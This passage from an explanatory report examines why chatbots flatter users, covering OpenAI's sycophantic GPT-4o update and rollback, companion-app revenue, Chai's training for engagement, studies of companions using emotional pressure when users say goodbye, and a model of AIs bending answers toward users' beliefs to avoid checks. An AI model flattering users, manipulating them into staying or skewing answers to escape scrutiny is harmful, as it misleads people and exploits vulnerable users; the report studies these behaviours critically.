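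Several things could explain why a version that did well with test users then provoked such a backlash. The people who complained may have been unusually vocal, or flattery may please people in single replies but annoy them over several days. Publicity could also have contributed. Users shared the most absurd replies, so many people saw flattery addressed to someone else, and observers judge flattery more harshly than its targets do. The available accounts don't show which explanation matters most.

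The rollback removed only part of the problem. It restored GG, a version from late March and one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Allan Brooks's conversation about pi began in May, after the rollback.

OpenAI denies that tracking return visits means it wants people hooked. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company watches whether users come back "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is a reasonable defence of the measure in general, since people tend to abandon useless products. But HH had a higher return rate than the other candidate versions, and OpenAI decided within days that it was the wrong one to release.

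### GPT-5, and the users who missed GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Within days Altman promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying customers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

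Comparisons of the two models' replies suggest that tastes were fairly evenly divided. Surge AI, which supplies human ratings to AI developers, found that its evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of people who posted their results from a blind comparison website had preferred GPT-5. Neither test could measure the attachment of someone who had talked to GPT-4o for months, but the results suggest that the loudest complaints came from one side of a divided public, as they had in April, when the complaint was the opposite.

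OpenAI responded to the complaints. By mid-October, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the message said OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

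The reported parts of the memo don't propose more flattery, and OpenAI could increase daily use with a faster or more capable product. An Associated Press story in Newsday about Altman's later "code red" alert, in December 2025, lists speed, reliability and personalisation as the priorities. But a target for daily users rewards staff for whatever brings people back, and the HH test had shown them that a sycophantic version could do that.

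OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, despite renewed protests. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. If the percentage refers to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, the number would be 800,000. Both figures understate how many people liked GPT-4o, because OpenAI had offered it only to paying customers since August.

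At $20 a month, 100,000 subscribers would pay $24 million a year, and 800,000 would pay $192 million. OpenAI risked losing some of that money, which counts against the idea that it keeps any flattering product people will pay for. But the risk was limited, because customers who wanted a warmer chatbot could get one without leaving. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that OpenAI had used feedback from GPT-4o's admirers in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

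The controls could help separate warmth from sycophancy if OpenAI trained the model to change its tone without changing its judgement. However, a setting that customers choose for comfort could also weaken the model's corrections, and OpenAI would have to test each setting for this.

### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to change how it approves new versions:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can block a launch even when the A/B test looks good.
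- Tests for sycophancy become part of the review before release.
- The judgement of staff who talk to the model carries more weight, and some users can volunteer to try versions early.
- The company improves its A/B tests and announces even small updates, including their known limitations.

These promises address the weak points in the April decision. They matter most when testers dislike a new version that raises daily use, because keeping them then means giving up that increase.

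OpenAI did not promise to stop training on users' approval. When it introduced GPT-5, it wrote that it continuously trains the router, the part that chooses which model answers a question, on signals including which replies users prefer. Those signals also include measured correctness, which should limit how far the training favours pleasing answers.

One way to make approval less risky is to find out why people approve of a reply. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a prototype OpenAI published in January 2026, pairs contested prompts with written criteria for judging the replies. The criteria let researchers inspect why a crowd preferred one reply to another. A company could then keep rewarding replies for being clear without also rewarding them for taking the user's side.

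In October 2026, the Hungarian technology report *Egy korszak véget ér*, from PCWPlus, described a growing effort by OpenAI to make ChatGPT contradict users when that is justified. Later that month, the company revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The new version centres on five values and drops most rules about style, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the old and new versions similar overall in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), which includes a section on sycophancy.

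OpenAI already had a written rule against flattery when it released HH in April 2025. As Fortune pointed out at the time, the Model Spec said that the assistant should "not flatter" users "or agree with them all the time".

User reports don't settle whether the later changes have worked. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some people found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, while the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Five tests by one person can't rule out the pattern Williams and colleagues found, in which a model flatters a small group of receptive users and treats everyone else normally.

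## How companion apps and assistants earn from praise

How much a company could earn from praise depends on how it charges, because the value of a return visit depends on who pays for it. A subscriber who comes back for three hours and a free user who comes back for three minutes each add one to the count of daily users, but they affect the company's finances very differently.

| Way of charging | An extra hour of chat | An extra month of attachment |
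|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Adds computing cost but no revenue | Adds a monthly fee |
| Paid messages, gifts and intimacy features | Adds revenue when the user runs out of credit | Adds revenue if the user keeps buying |
| Advertising | Adds room for advertisements and information about the user | Adds another month of both |
| Sales commission | Adds revenue only if it leads to a purchase | Adds chances to recommend something |
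| Business contract | Adds cost, or revenue if the client pays by use | Adds revenue if the work satisfies the client |

These entries are based on who pays for what, and they don't show that praise causes users to stay an extra hour or subscribe for an extra month. Many companies also make money in several ways. Character.AI sold subscriptions and advertising, and its bankruptcy provided figures for each.

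### Character.AI's two hours a day

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026. The next day its chief executive, Colin Adams, described the business in a sworn court statement, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. The app had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. In August 2026 it took in $5.3 million, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. It was losing $8–9 million a month.

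Computing was the largest problem. The company spent $56.1 million on it from January to August, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026), or about $7 million a month. That works out to about 58 cents a month per user, before staff and legal costs, while the average user brought in about 44 cents.

These figures suggest that an hour of chat cost roughly 3 cents, assuming a third of the monthly users were active on a given day for two hours each, or 240 million hours a month. A subscription cost $9.99 a month, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. At that rate, a subscriber would have to chat for more than 11 hours a day to use up the fee. Long sessions add cost under a flat subscription, but a devoted subscriber was probably still profitable. The losses came mostly from people who paid nothing. If every subscriber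 paid the full price, $2.8 million a month means about 280,000 subscribers, or roughly 2% of monthly users.

Advertising earned about 36 cents for every dollar the company spent on computing, which wasn't enough to make up the difference. Some of that computing served subscribers, so the ratio for free users was somewhat better, but an extra hour from a free user probably still lost money. Praise would have reduced the losses if it persuaded users to subscribe or stay subscribed, but increased them if it only kept free users talking.

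Monthly subscription revenue did grow from its January 2024 level of $0.6 million, and the company credits "increased marketing and other efforts". Time per user grew too. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* had earlier reported 80 minutes a day and 20 million monthly users, citing the previous chief executive. An average also rises when casual users leave, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the characters became more captivating. Rijo notes that it is unclear from the declaration whether the 120-minute figure dates from before or after the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats.

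The price bid for the company is another measure of what users' attachment is worth. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a buyer bid just over $32 million for the app, its brand and its models, subject to court approval at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8. That is about six months' revenue, or $2.70 per monthly user, whereas investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company also stated in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without the legal problems.

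Critics say that Character.AI built praise into its product to lengthen conversations. Garcia (2025), a bereaved parent who sued the company, told the US Senate that it had deliberately given its chatbots a heightened sycophancy that "constantly mirrors and validates" children's emotions. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges in a complaint that the characters put engagement above children's wellbeing. The revenue figures are not evidence for or against these allegations. The Attorney General also points out that users created some of the characters and the company created others. A user can write a flattering character that becomes popular because other users choose it, without any design by the company.

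Companion apps as a whole earn substantial revenue despite Character.AI's failure. PYMNTS puts their mobile revenue at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times that of the same quarter in 2023. At its August rate, Character.AI's subscription revenue would be about 6% of that $150 million. Everything-PR's *AI Girlfriend Marketing* (2026) also includes Replika and the companions in xAI's chatbot Grok in this fast-growing category, though neither Replika's maker nor xAI has published accounts of its companion business as detailed as Character.AI's.

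### Gifts, chapters and faster intimacy

Some companion apps sell small extras, as mobile games do. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched one called Maoxiang in March 2024. Its users can subscribe for 25 yuan a month (under $4) or buy a virtual currency called "cat food", at 1 yuan for 100 units, to spend on things such as new story chapters. In the first quarter of 2026, Maoxiang earned more on iPhones and iPads than any other generative AI app in China, according to Huxiu's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026). That put it ahead of Doubao, ByteDance's general assistant, which has more than 200 million daily users. Maoxiang has had between 1 and 2 million monthly users for most of its existence.

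Maoxiang's users average 14.8 minutes a day on the app, about an eighth of Character.AI's figure. Its total revenue from Apple devices is a little over $22 million, which excludes Android and advertising. If that revenue came in evenly over 30 months from 1.5 million monthly users, the app earned about 49 cents a month from each, slightly more than Character.AI does. The comparison is rough and the two markets differ, but it suggests that what an app sells matters more for revenue than how long people use it.

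Enjoy-AI Town, a life-simulation game with AI characters, charges for closeness more directly. Players spend coins on food and gifts tied to a character's intimacy level, and a subscription makes the relationship develop faster, according to Huxiu's *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026). In the 30 days to November 28, 2026, the app earned $3.01 million, almost five times as much as in the previous 30 days, while downloads rose by 74%. About 86% of that revenue came from the United States.

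These players are plausibly paying in part for flattery, since a character that has grown fond of someone will presumably say so. But they also pay for plots, houses and pets, and Huxiu doesn't break down the spending. The characters also forget things, repeat themselves and act out of character, so the app's success doesn't depend on very good conversation.

An app that charges for intimacy also has a reason to hold back some affection and praise. If every character adored the player from the start, nobody would need to buy gifts to win them over. The students in Fujiwara and colleagues' study preferred praise they had to earn, so rationing praise might please players more as well as bring in more money.

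### How Chai trained chatbots to keep people talking

A/B tests can connect a chatbot's replies to later use, and the companion company Chai Research published some in 2023. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started with GPT-J 6B, a language model that is small and old by current standards, and trained it further on novels and other literature. They then added a second model that chose among its replies:

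1. They collected 50 million partial conversations from the app, each ending with a reply from the chatbot.
2. They labelled the replies automatically. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user went on talking afterwards. In another, it counted as engaging if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply.
3. They trained a small reward model to predict these labels.
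4. When a user wrote a message, the chatbot generated four candidate replies, and the app showed only the one with the highest score.

Unlike the training methods in the last section, this method left the chatbot unchanged. It also needed no ratings, because users provided the label by continuing to talk.

The best version made conversations up to 70% longer. To measure retention, the researchers assigned at least 10,000 new users to each version and counted how many were still using the app on day 30. The table shows the percentage change from a chatbot without a reward model.

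| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. For example, if 10 in 100 new users would normally remain after a month, about 13 would remain with the best version.

The version that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. The version that avoided replies users rejected barely lengthened conversations but kept about twice as many extra users as the first. A subscription company should therefore prefer to avoid bad replies, while one funded by advertising has more reason to value long conversations as well. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar pattern for Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo, where the 10% of users with the longest sessions had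 fewer sessions, though this is only a correlation.

Chai also tried rewarding replies that users were likely to give the top rating of four stars. This had no clear effect on conversation length (an increase of 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5). Rewarding replies likely to get at least three stars increased it by 9.8%. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so a top rating was a poor guide to what would keep them talking. This is some evidence against the idea that a company can raise use just by training for enthusiastic approval.

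Choosing each reply from eight candidates instead of four lengthened Chai's conversations by a further 6.9%, but it doubled the computing cost of generating replies, so the researchers kept to four.

The experiment by Irvine and colleagues is good evidence that a company can detect what brings users back and select for it. Because they never measured praise, it isn't evidence that praise brings users back. Their reward model might have scored compliments highly, but it might equally have done so for flirtation, cliffhangers or replies that made sense.

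### What companions do when the user says goodbye

Companion apps can also prolong a conversation by using emotional pressure to make it awkward to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied this tactic in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Although the tactic differs from praise, the study shows how keeping users longer can hurt the seller.

The researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six apps, with GPT-4o playing the user, and ended each with a goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used it.

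Chai's low rate is striking because the company had openly trained its chatbot to keep people talking. Chai may have changed its methods in the two years between the studies, but optimising for engagement evidently doesn't always lead chatbots to pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so some of the pressure may have come from how those characters were written.

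In three sets of chatbot conversations, only 11.5% to 23.2% contained a goodbye. If the same held for the five apps, users would meet this kind of pressure in roughly 4–9% of conversations. The share would be higher among heavy users, who say goodbye more often.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered either neutrally or with one of five lines based on the apps' replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

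| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
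| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times evidently refers to the number of messages. Time rose about sixfold at most, which was 82 seconds.

People stayed because the chatbot's promise of one more thing made them curious, not because they were enjoying themselves. Anger also helped explain the extra messages, but only a minority of replies to each of the chatbot's lines were negative, and polite replies were more common. Among 250 participants who wrote back, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely. When the chatbot wrote that it was grabbing the user's arm, about a third objected, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?"

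Forceful lines also made readers much more inclined to quit and to warn others about the app. The curiosity line did not have this effect, which makes it the most attractive to a company. However, the neutral farewell in that study was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may itself have put some readers off, so the curiosity line might have looked worse against a warmer goodbye. Readers in the study also could not actually cancel anything.

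Character.AI's accounts suggest that the extra seconds earn little by themselves. An additional 82 seconds would earn about 0.02 cents at the company's average advertising revenue, again assuming that a third of its users were active each day. It would take roughly 40,000 such delays to replace one lost monthly subscription. The tactic is profitable only if it makes people more likely to return, for example by building a habit, and De Freitas and colleagues didn't follow participants to find out whether it does.

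Flattering users may offer companies a better balance of gains and risks than pressuring them, because flattery makes people like the product. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side, whereas being told "I exist solely for you" made them want to leave.

### What ChatGPT's advertisers pay for

Advertising in ChatGPT began in February 2026, and its annualized revenue reached $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By autumn, ads ran in 83 countries and had drawn more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the annualized figure at $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion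 after a spike on Cyber Monday.

ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, so at the pre-holiday rate advertising brings in about $2 per user per year. A subscriber at $20 a month pays $240 a year, about 120 times as much, so OpenAI still gains far more by persuading someone to subscribe than by showing them more advertisements. Not every user sees advertisements, so the average for those who do is higher than $2.

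Character.AI's advertising earned only about $2.50 per monthly user per year, even though those users spent two hours a day in the app. Part of the reason is probably what users talk about. ChatGPT's advertising system uses a language model to interpret what a user wants over several turns of a conversation, then auctions the advertising space (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). Someone who mentions a renovation, then a budget, then a leaking roof is easier to match with an advertiser than someone who chats with a vampire character all evening.

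A company that sells advertising has a reason to want users to confide in its chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people disclosed more to humanlike agents. If validation also makes people talk more openly, it would make them more valuable to advertisers. This is an inference, because the cited research studied humanlike design, not praise.

Agreement may be worth more to advertisers than compliments. Suppose a user wonders whether to replace a kitchen that still works. A chatbot that endorses the plan creates a customer for cabinet sellers, even if it never praises the user. The incentive is more direct when the chatbot's company earns a sales commission, since it makes money only if the user buys. When OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on completed purchases. But bad recommendations lead users to return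 goods and stop asking for advice, so a company that expects years of commissions also has a reason to be honest.

### Who pays for the other assistants

Essentially all revenue from consumer AI has come from subscriptions and usage charges, according to *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm led Character.AI's 2023 funding round, so it has a stake in this market. In August 2026, 4.5% of US consumers paid for a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, although nearly half reported using AI.

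The five main assistants depend on different customers:

- ChatGPT has subscriptions, business customers, developers who pay by use, and advertising.
- Claude has personal subscribers, business customers and developers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising.
- Gemini has subscribers too, but Google can also support it with profits from advertising elsewhere.
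- Meta AI belongs to a company that lives on advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with the assistant to personalise the advertisements and posts they see.
- Grok has subscribers, and its companion characters give xAI a product to sell to people who want company as well as answers.

The most profitable customers seem to want something other than praise. Moore reports that the top 10% of spenders account for about half of all consumer spending on AI, and that they disproportionately buy tools for coding, productivity and creative work. If an assistant praises faulty code, the programmer will find out when the program fails. Employers have even less reason to pay for praise, since they want correct work and don't enjoy the praise themselves. In Naveed and Fain's tests, a model instructed to be objective was right far more often under pressure than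 the ordinary one, and businesses should be willing to pay for that difference.

This incentive has limits. An employer may choose an assistant by asking staff which one they like, which makes approval matter again. A company may also use the same underlying model for programmers and for lonely people, so business customers' demands could make a consumer product more candid, or consumer tastes could make a business product more flattering. Ranking products by spending can also hide the companion market. Moore's ranking excludes products designed mainly for sexual content, so their absence is not evidence that demand for them has fallen.

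### Measured effects and inferred ones

None of this evidence covers the whole path from praise to revenue. Chai measured how choosing different replies affected retention, but it didn't isolate praise or report payments. De Freitas and colleagues isolated particular lines and measured minutes of use, but the lines weren't praise and the wish to quit was hypothetical. OpenAI's test of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, measured real return visits but didn't isolate flattery either. The revenue figures for Character.AI, Maoxiang and Enjoy-AI Town reflect real payments, but nobody varied how much the characters praised users.

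The evidence linking praise to revenue combines results from different products. People say they would return to a chatbot that sides with them, companies can select replies that make people return, and returning subscribers pay. Each step is plausible, and the last is nearly certain, but the size of the combined effect is unknown. It could be too small for a company to notice among the effects of price, speed and ability.

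### What companies say about time spent

When OpenAI set out its advertising plans in January 2026, it said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Andrea Vallone had likewise said earlier that the company optimises for retention, not engagement. The policy makes commercial sense while subscriptions earn much more per person than advertisements. But a company can follow it and still profit from flattery, because flattery may bring people back without making any one visit longer. The memo behind OpenAI's "Code Orange" set a target for daily users rather than for time spent.

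Anthropic argued in its February announcement that advertising would create an incentive to maximise how long people use Claude and how often they return. The argument is fair, though it also serves Anthropic's interests as a competitor of OpenAI. Companies that sell subscriptions also benefit when users return, so going without advertising removes only part of the incentive.

In a paper on Chai's chatbots, Irvine and colleagues wrote that commercial companies often aim to optimise retention, and they presented longer conversations as the goal of their work. They assumed that people who keep talking to a chatbot they use for entertainment are enjoying it. This assumption can fail, since participants in De Freitas and colleagues' research sent more messages without enjoying the conversation more.

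Outsiders can check what a chatbot does much more easily than what a company optimises for. Researchers can count how often a chatbot tries to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, or agrees with them without good reason, and market research firms estimate visits and minutes. These figures don't show which measure a company uses to decide whether to release a new version, or whether staff have a target for it. That information has come from employees who talked to journalists, as with the HH test. Even the sworn figures from Character.AI became public only because the company went bankrupt.

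Chai's experiment is an exception because the company released its models along with the anonymised conversations and labels, which researchers could still use. Anyone could write pairs of replies that differ only in whether they praise the user, then score them with the reward model. This would test whether the model, which was trained to keep people talking, had learned to prefer compliments.

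## Whether competition pushes companies toward more flattery

If users like being told they are right, a company that makes its chatbot more candid than its rivals' will lose some of them, and must either accept the loss or bring the flattery back. Cheng and colleagues drew a similar conclusion in *Science* after finding that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side. They write that because users like sycophancy and it drives engagement, "there has been little incentive for sycophancy to diminish". Competition should make this worse, since a company without rivals is less likely to lose customers by annoying them a little.

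But even if most users prefer flattery, competition doesn't force every company to flatter. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people choose between a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 273 chose the sycophantic one. The test statistic they report implies that 125 and 102 people chose the other two. If two companies of equal quality and price served customers with these tastes and both flattered, each would get half the users, and one that switched to candour would get at most 45%. If three such companies all flattered, each would get a third, and one that switched could get up to 45%. The argument that competition pushes companies toward flattery is therefore strongest in a market with only two companies, or among users who nearly all want flattery.

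### An experiment with extra flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether people want a chatbot that flatters more than current products do. In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each worked through ten of 30 decision tasks. They might divide money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimate a tax bill, or decide how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most of the tasks involved real money. Participants read each problem and said which way they were leaning, and then one of three things happened:

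- They made their decision without a chat.
- They first talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had instructions meant to imitate a consumer product.
- They first talked to an extra-sycophantic chatbot, which had the same instructions plus one to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

Each participant went through all three on different tasks. An AI judge, whose ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants, counted the arguments in each conversation. On average, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the view the participant already leaned toward, compared with 77% for the extra-sycophantic one.

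After each chat, participants rated it and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation. The researchers acted on this choice for a random 1% of participants, so people had a reason to answer honestly. Participants didn't know which version they had used.

| | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
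| Enjoyment (1–5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

The effects of extra sycophancy are all small, and the fall in demand is not statistically significant at the 5% level (95% confidence interval about −3.1 to +0.1 points). Extra flattery may not have put people off, but it is unlikely to have attracted many. The newer model raised demand almost four times as much as the extra flattery lowered it, which suggests that a company would do better to work on making its model more capable.

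Extra sycophancy probably made the chatbot less useful because it took the place of information. The extra-sycophantic chatbot mentioned fewer objective facts and gave the right answer less often. Participants were also more eager to consult a chatbot on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones, so many of them presumably wanted help more than approval.

The ordinary chatbot helped somewhat, despite its bias. Participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat, and they made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen. With the extra-sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chat.

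### Sycophancy since 2024

If companies were competing to flatter, their models should have become more sycophantic over time. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by sending the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chatbots as of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. A few early models were moderately less sycophantic, but otherwise there was no upward trend. Since 2024 the average share of supporting arguments has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. All 102 models were also less sycophantic than the experiment's extra-sycophantic chatbot, so companies could easily offer more flattering models than they do.

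Google's models don't show a steady rise either, since the increase that Keough found in the Gemini 2.5 generation had largely disappeared by 3.0.

Rival companies' models also still differ widely in how much they bend to users' opinions. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how closely the confidence a model expresses in a factual claim follows the user's. A score of 0 means the user's opinion makes no difference, and a score of 20 means the model moves about a fifth as far as the user does. In conversation, current flagship models ranged from about 0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If candour about facts quickly drove users away, these scores should be closer together.

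These results are evidence against a continuing race toward more flattery, but companies may have reached the level that users like before 2024 and stayed there. The 102 models answered questions about topics such as savings and taxes, and the trend could be different for questions about a divorce.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a chatbot that sided with them and were more willing to return to it, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly preferred the less sycophantic of two chatbots. The two studies made different comparisons, and people talked about different things in them. Naveed and Fain's experiments with GPT-5.4-mini fall between the two.

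| Subject of the conversation | Less flattery than in ordinary products | More flattery than in ordinary products |
|---|---|---|
| Personal problems | Liked less (Cheng and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues) | Not tested directly |
| Opinions and emails | Liked less (Naveed and Fain) | No detectable difference (Naveed and Fain) |
| Short decision tasks, mostly paid | Not tested | Liked slightly less (Conlon and Schwardmann) |

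The simplest explanation is that the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues in effect compared ordinary support with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann started from an ordinary chatbot and added flattery. If this is the whole explanation, the topic of conversation shouldn't matter. People doing the paid tasks would dislike a chatbot that argued against them, and people with personal problems would gain nothing from extra flattery.

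Another possibility is that people want different things in different situations. Someone who can earn $3 for a correct answer has a reason to prefer facts, while someone who has quarrelled with a sister may mainly want support. If so, extra flattery would make a chatbot more popular for personal problems while making it slightly less popular for tax questions. This would be a particular concern with AI companions, which people use mostly for personal conversation.

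Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users have a preferred level of validation and that existing products may already be close to it. If so, people would dislike a change in either direction, whatever the subject, and small changes would have very small effects, because liking hardly varies near its peak. The 1.5-point fall in demand and the lack of a trend since 2024 both fit this explanation well.

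Every result in the table can be explained if the studies used different comparison points and people prefer a certain level of flattery. However, nobody has run the study that would test the second explanation. It would let people discuss their own conflicts with an ordinary chatbot or a more flattering one, then record which they chose to use again. Until then, the evidence that the market has stopped rewarding extra flattery applies mainly to assistants.

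### When agreement avoids scrutiny

A company might gain from a chatbot that agrees with users even if nobody enjoyed the agreement. Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model such a case mathematically in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*. (Xiaoyu Cheng is an economist, not the Myra Cheng who led the experiments on personal advice.) In the model, a company advertises how well its AI does in its best subjects, such as graduate-level mathematics. A user asks about something else, such as the cost of renovating a house, and doesn't know whether the AI is equally good at that. The company wants her to believe it is, because she will stop using the AI once she is convinced it is worse than advertised.

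The model uses a few terms in a special sense:

- The prior is what the user already believes and has told the AI. Say she expects the renovation to cost $50,000.
- Precision is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight the AI's own evidence deserves, relative to the prior. If the evidence points to $60,000, an AI with a precision of 0.9 should estimate $59,000, and one with a precision of 0.6 should estimate $56,000.
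- Advertised precision is what the company claims, and domain precision is what the AI actually has on this topic.
- A check means that the user finds out the true cost.
- An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the prior than the AI's own estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away. If the AI's estimate is $56,000, then $54,000 is sycophantic and $58,000 is exaggerated.

The company decides in advance how the AI will turn its estimates into answers, and the user knows this policy. After each answer, and after any check, she revises the odds that the AI is as precise as advertised. The company tries to keep those odds high, so its loss is the average fall in their natural logarithm. The loss has three parts:

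loss = mismatch + (cost per check × probability of a check) + exposed distortion

Mismatch measures how much the AI's answers overall differ from those of an AI as precise as advertised. It matters even if the user never checks anything. The middle part arises because checks reveal that a less precise AI tends to be farther from the truth, even when it answers honestly. Exposed distortion is the additional error that checks reveal when the company has moved an answer away from the AI's own estimate. It increases with the square of the distance moved.

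The cost per check depends only on the two precisions:

cost per check = ½ × (*R* − 1 − ln *R*), where *R* = (1 − domain precision) ÷ (1 − advertised precision)

With an advertised precision of 0.9 and a domain precision of 0.6, *R* is 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4, and each check lowers the log odds that the AI is as good as advertised by ½ × (4 − 1 − 1.39), or about 0.81. A user who first thought the AI equally likely to be as good as advertised or worse would, after one check, be about 31% confident that it was as good.

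If she checks every answer with the same probability, the company does best to make the AI exaggerate rather than agree with her. A precise AI relies more on its own evidence, so its answers are further from the prior, and a less precise one has to go further than its evidence justifies to resemble it. Checking more often reduces the exaggeration but never eliminates it. If she never checks, the best policy is to multiply every departure from the prior by √(0.9 ÷ 0.6), or 1.22, which turns an estimate of $56,000 into about $57,300. If she checks every answer, the factor falls to 1.04 and the answer to about $56,300.

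People don't usually check every answer equally, though. Someone who expected $50,000 may accept an answer of $51,000 but call a builder about an answer of $70,000. An answer close to her expectations often avoids the 0.81 cost of a check, so the company can gain by moving some answers toward what she believes. Cheng and Reshidi prove that this happens if surprising answers attract enough additional checks. Suppose the precisions are 0.9 and 0.6 and the user always checks very surprising answers. By their formula, the company can gain this way if she checks unsurprising answers less than about 75% of the time and her checking rises steeply with surprise.

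In this model, competition can increase sycophancy even if no company is trying to please users. When a company advertises higher precision, each check becomes more damaging and the company moves more answers toward the user's beliefs. Companies that compete to advertise their chatbots' ability could therefore make them more agreeable on topics where they are weaker. The effect disappears when the AI is almost as good as advertised or when it knows almost nothing about the topic. Removing users' ratings from training would not remove this incentive.

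Cheng and Reshidi don't test this theory on real products. The theory assumes that the company knows where its AI is weak and that the user understands the company's policy. It also explains agreement but not compliments. However, a company could get a similar result with less calculation. If users leave when they catch errors, and mostly check answers that surprise them, an A/B test of retention will tend to favour the version that surprises them less.

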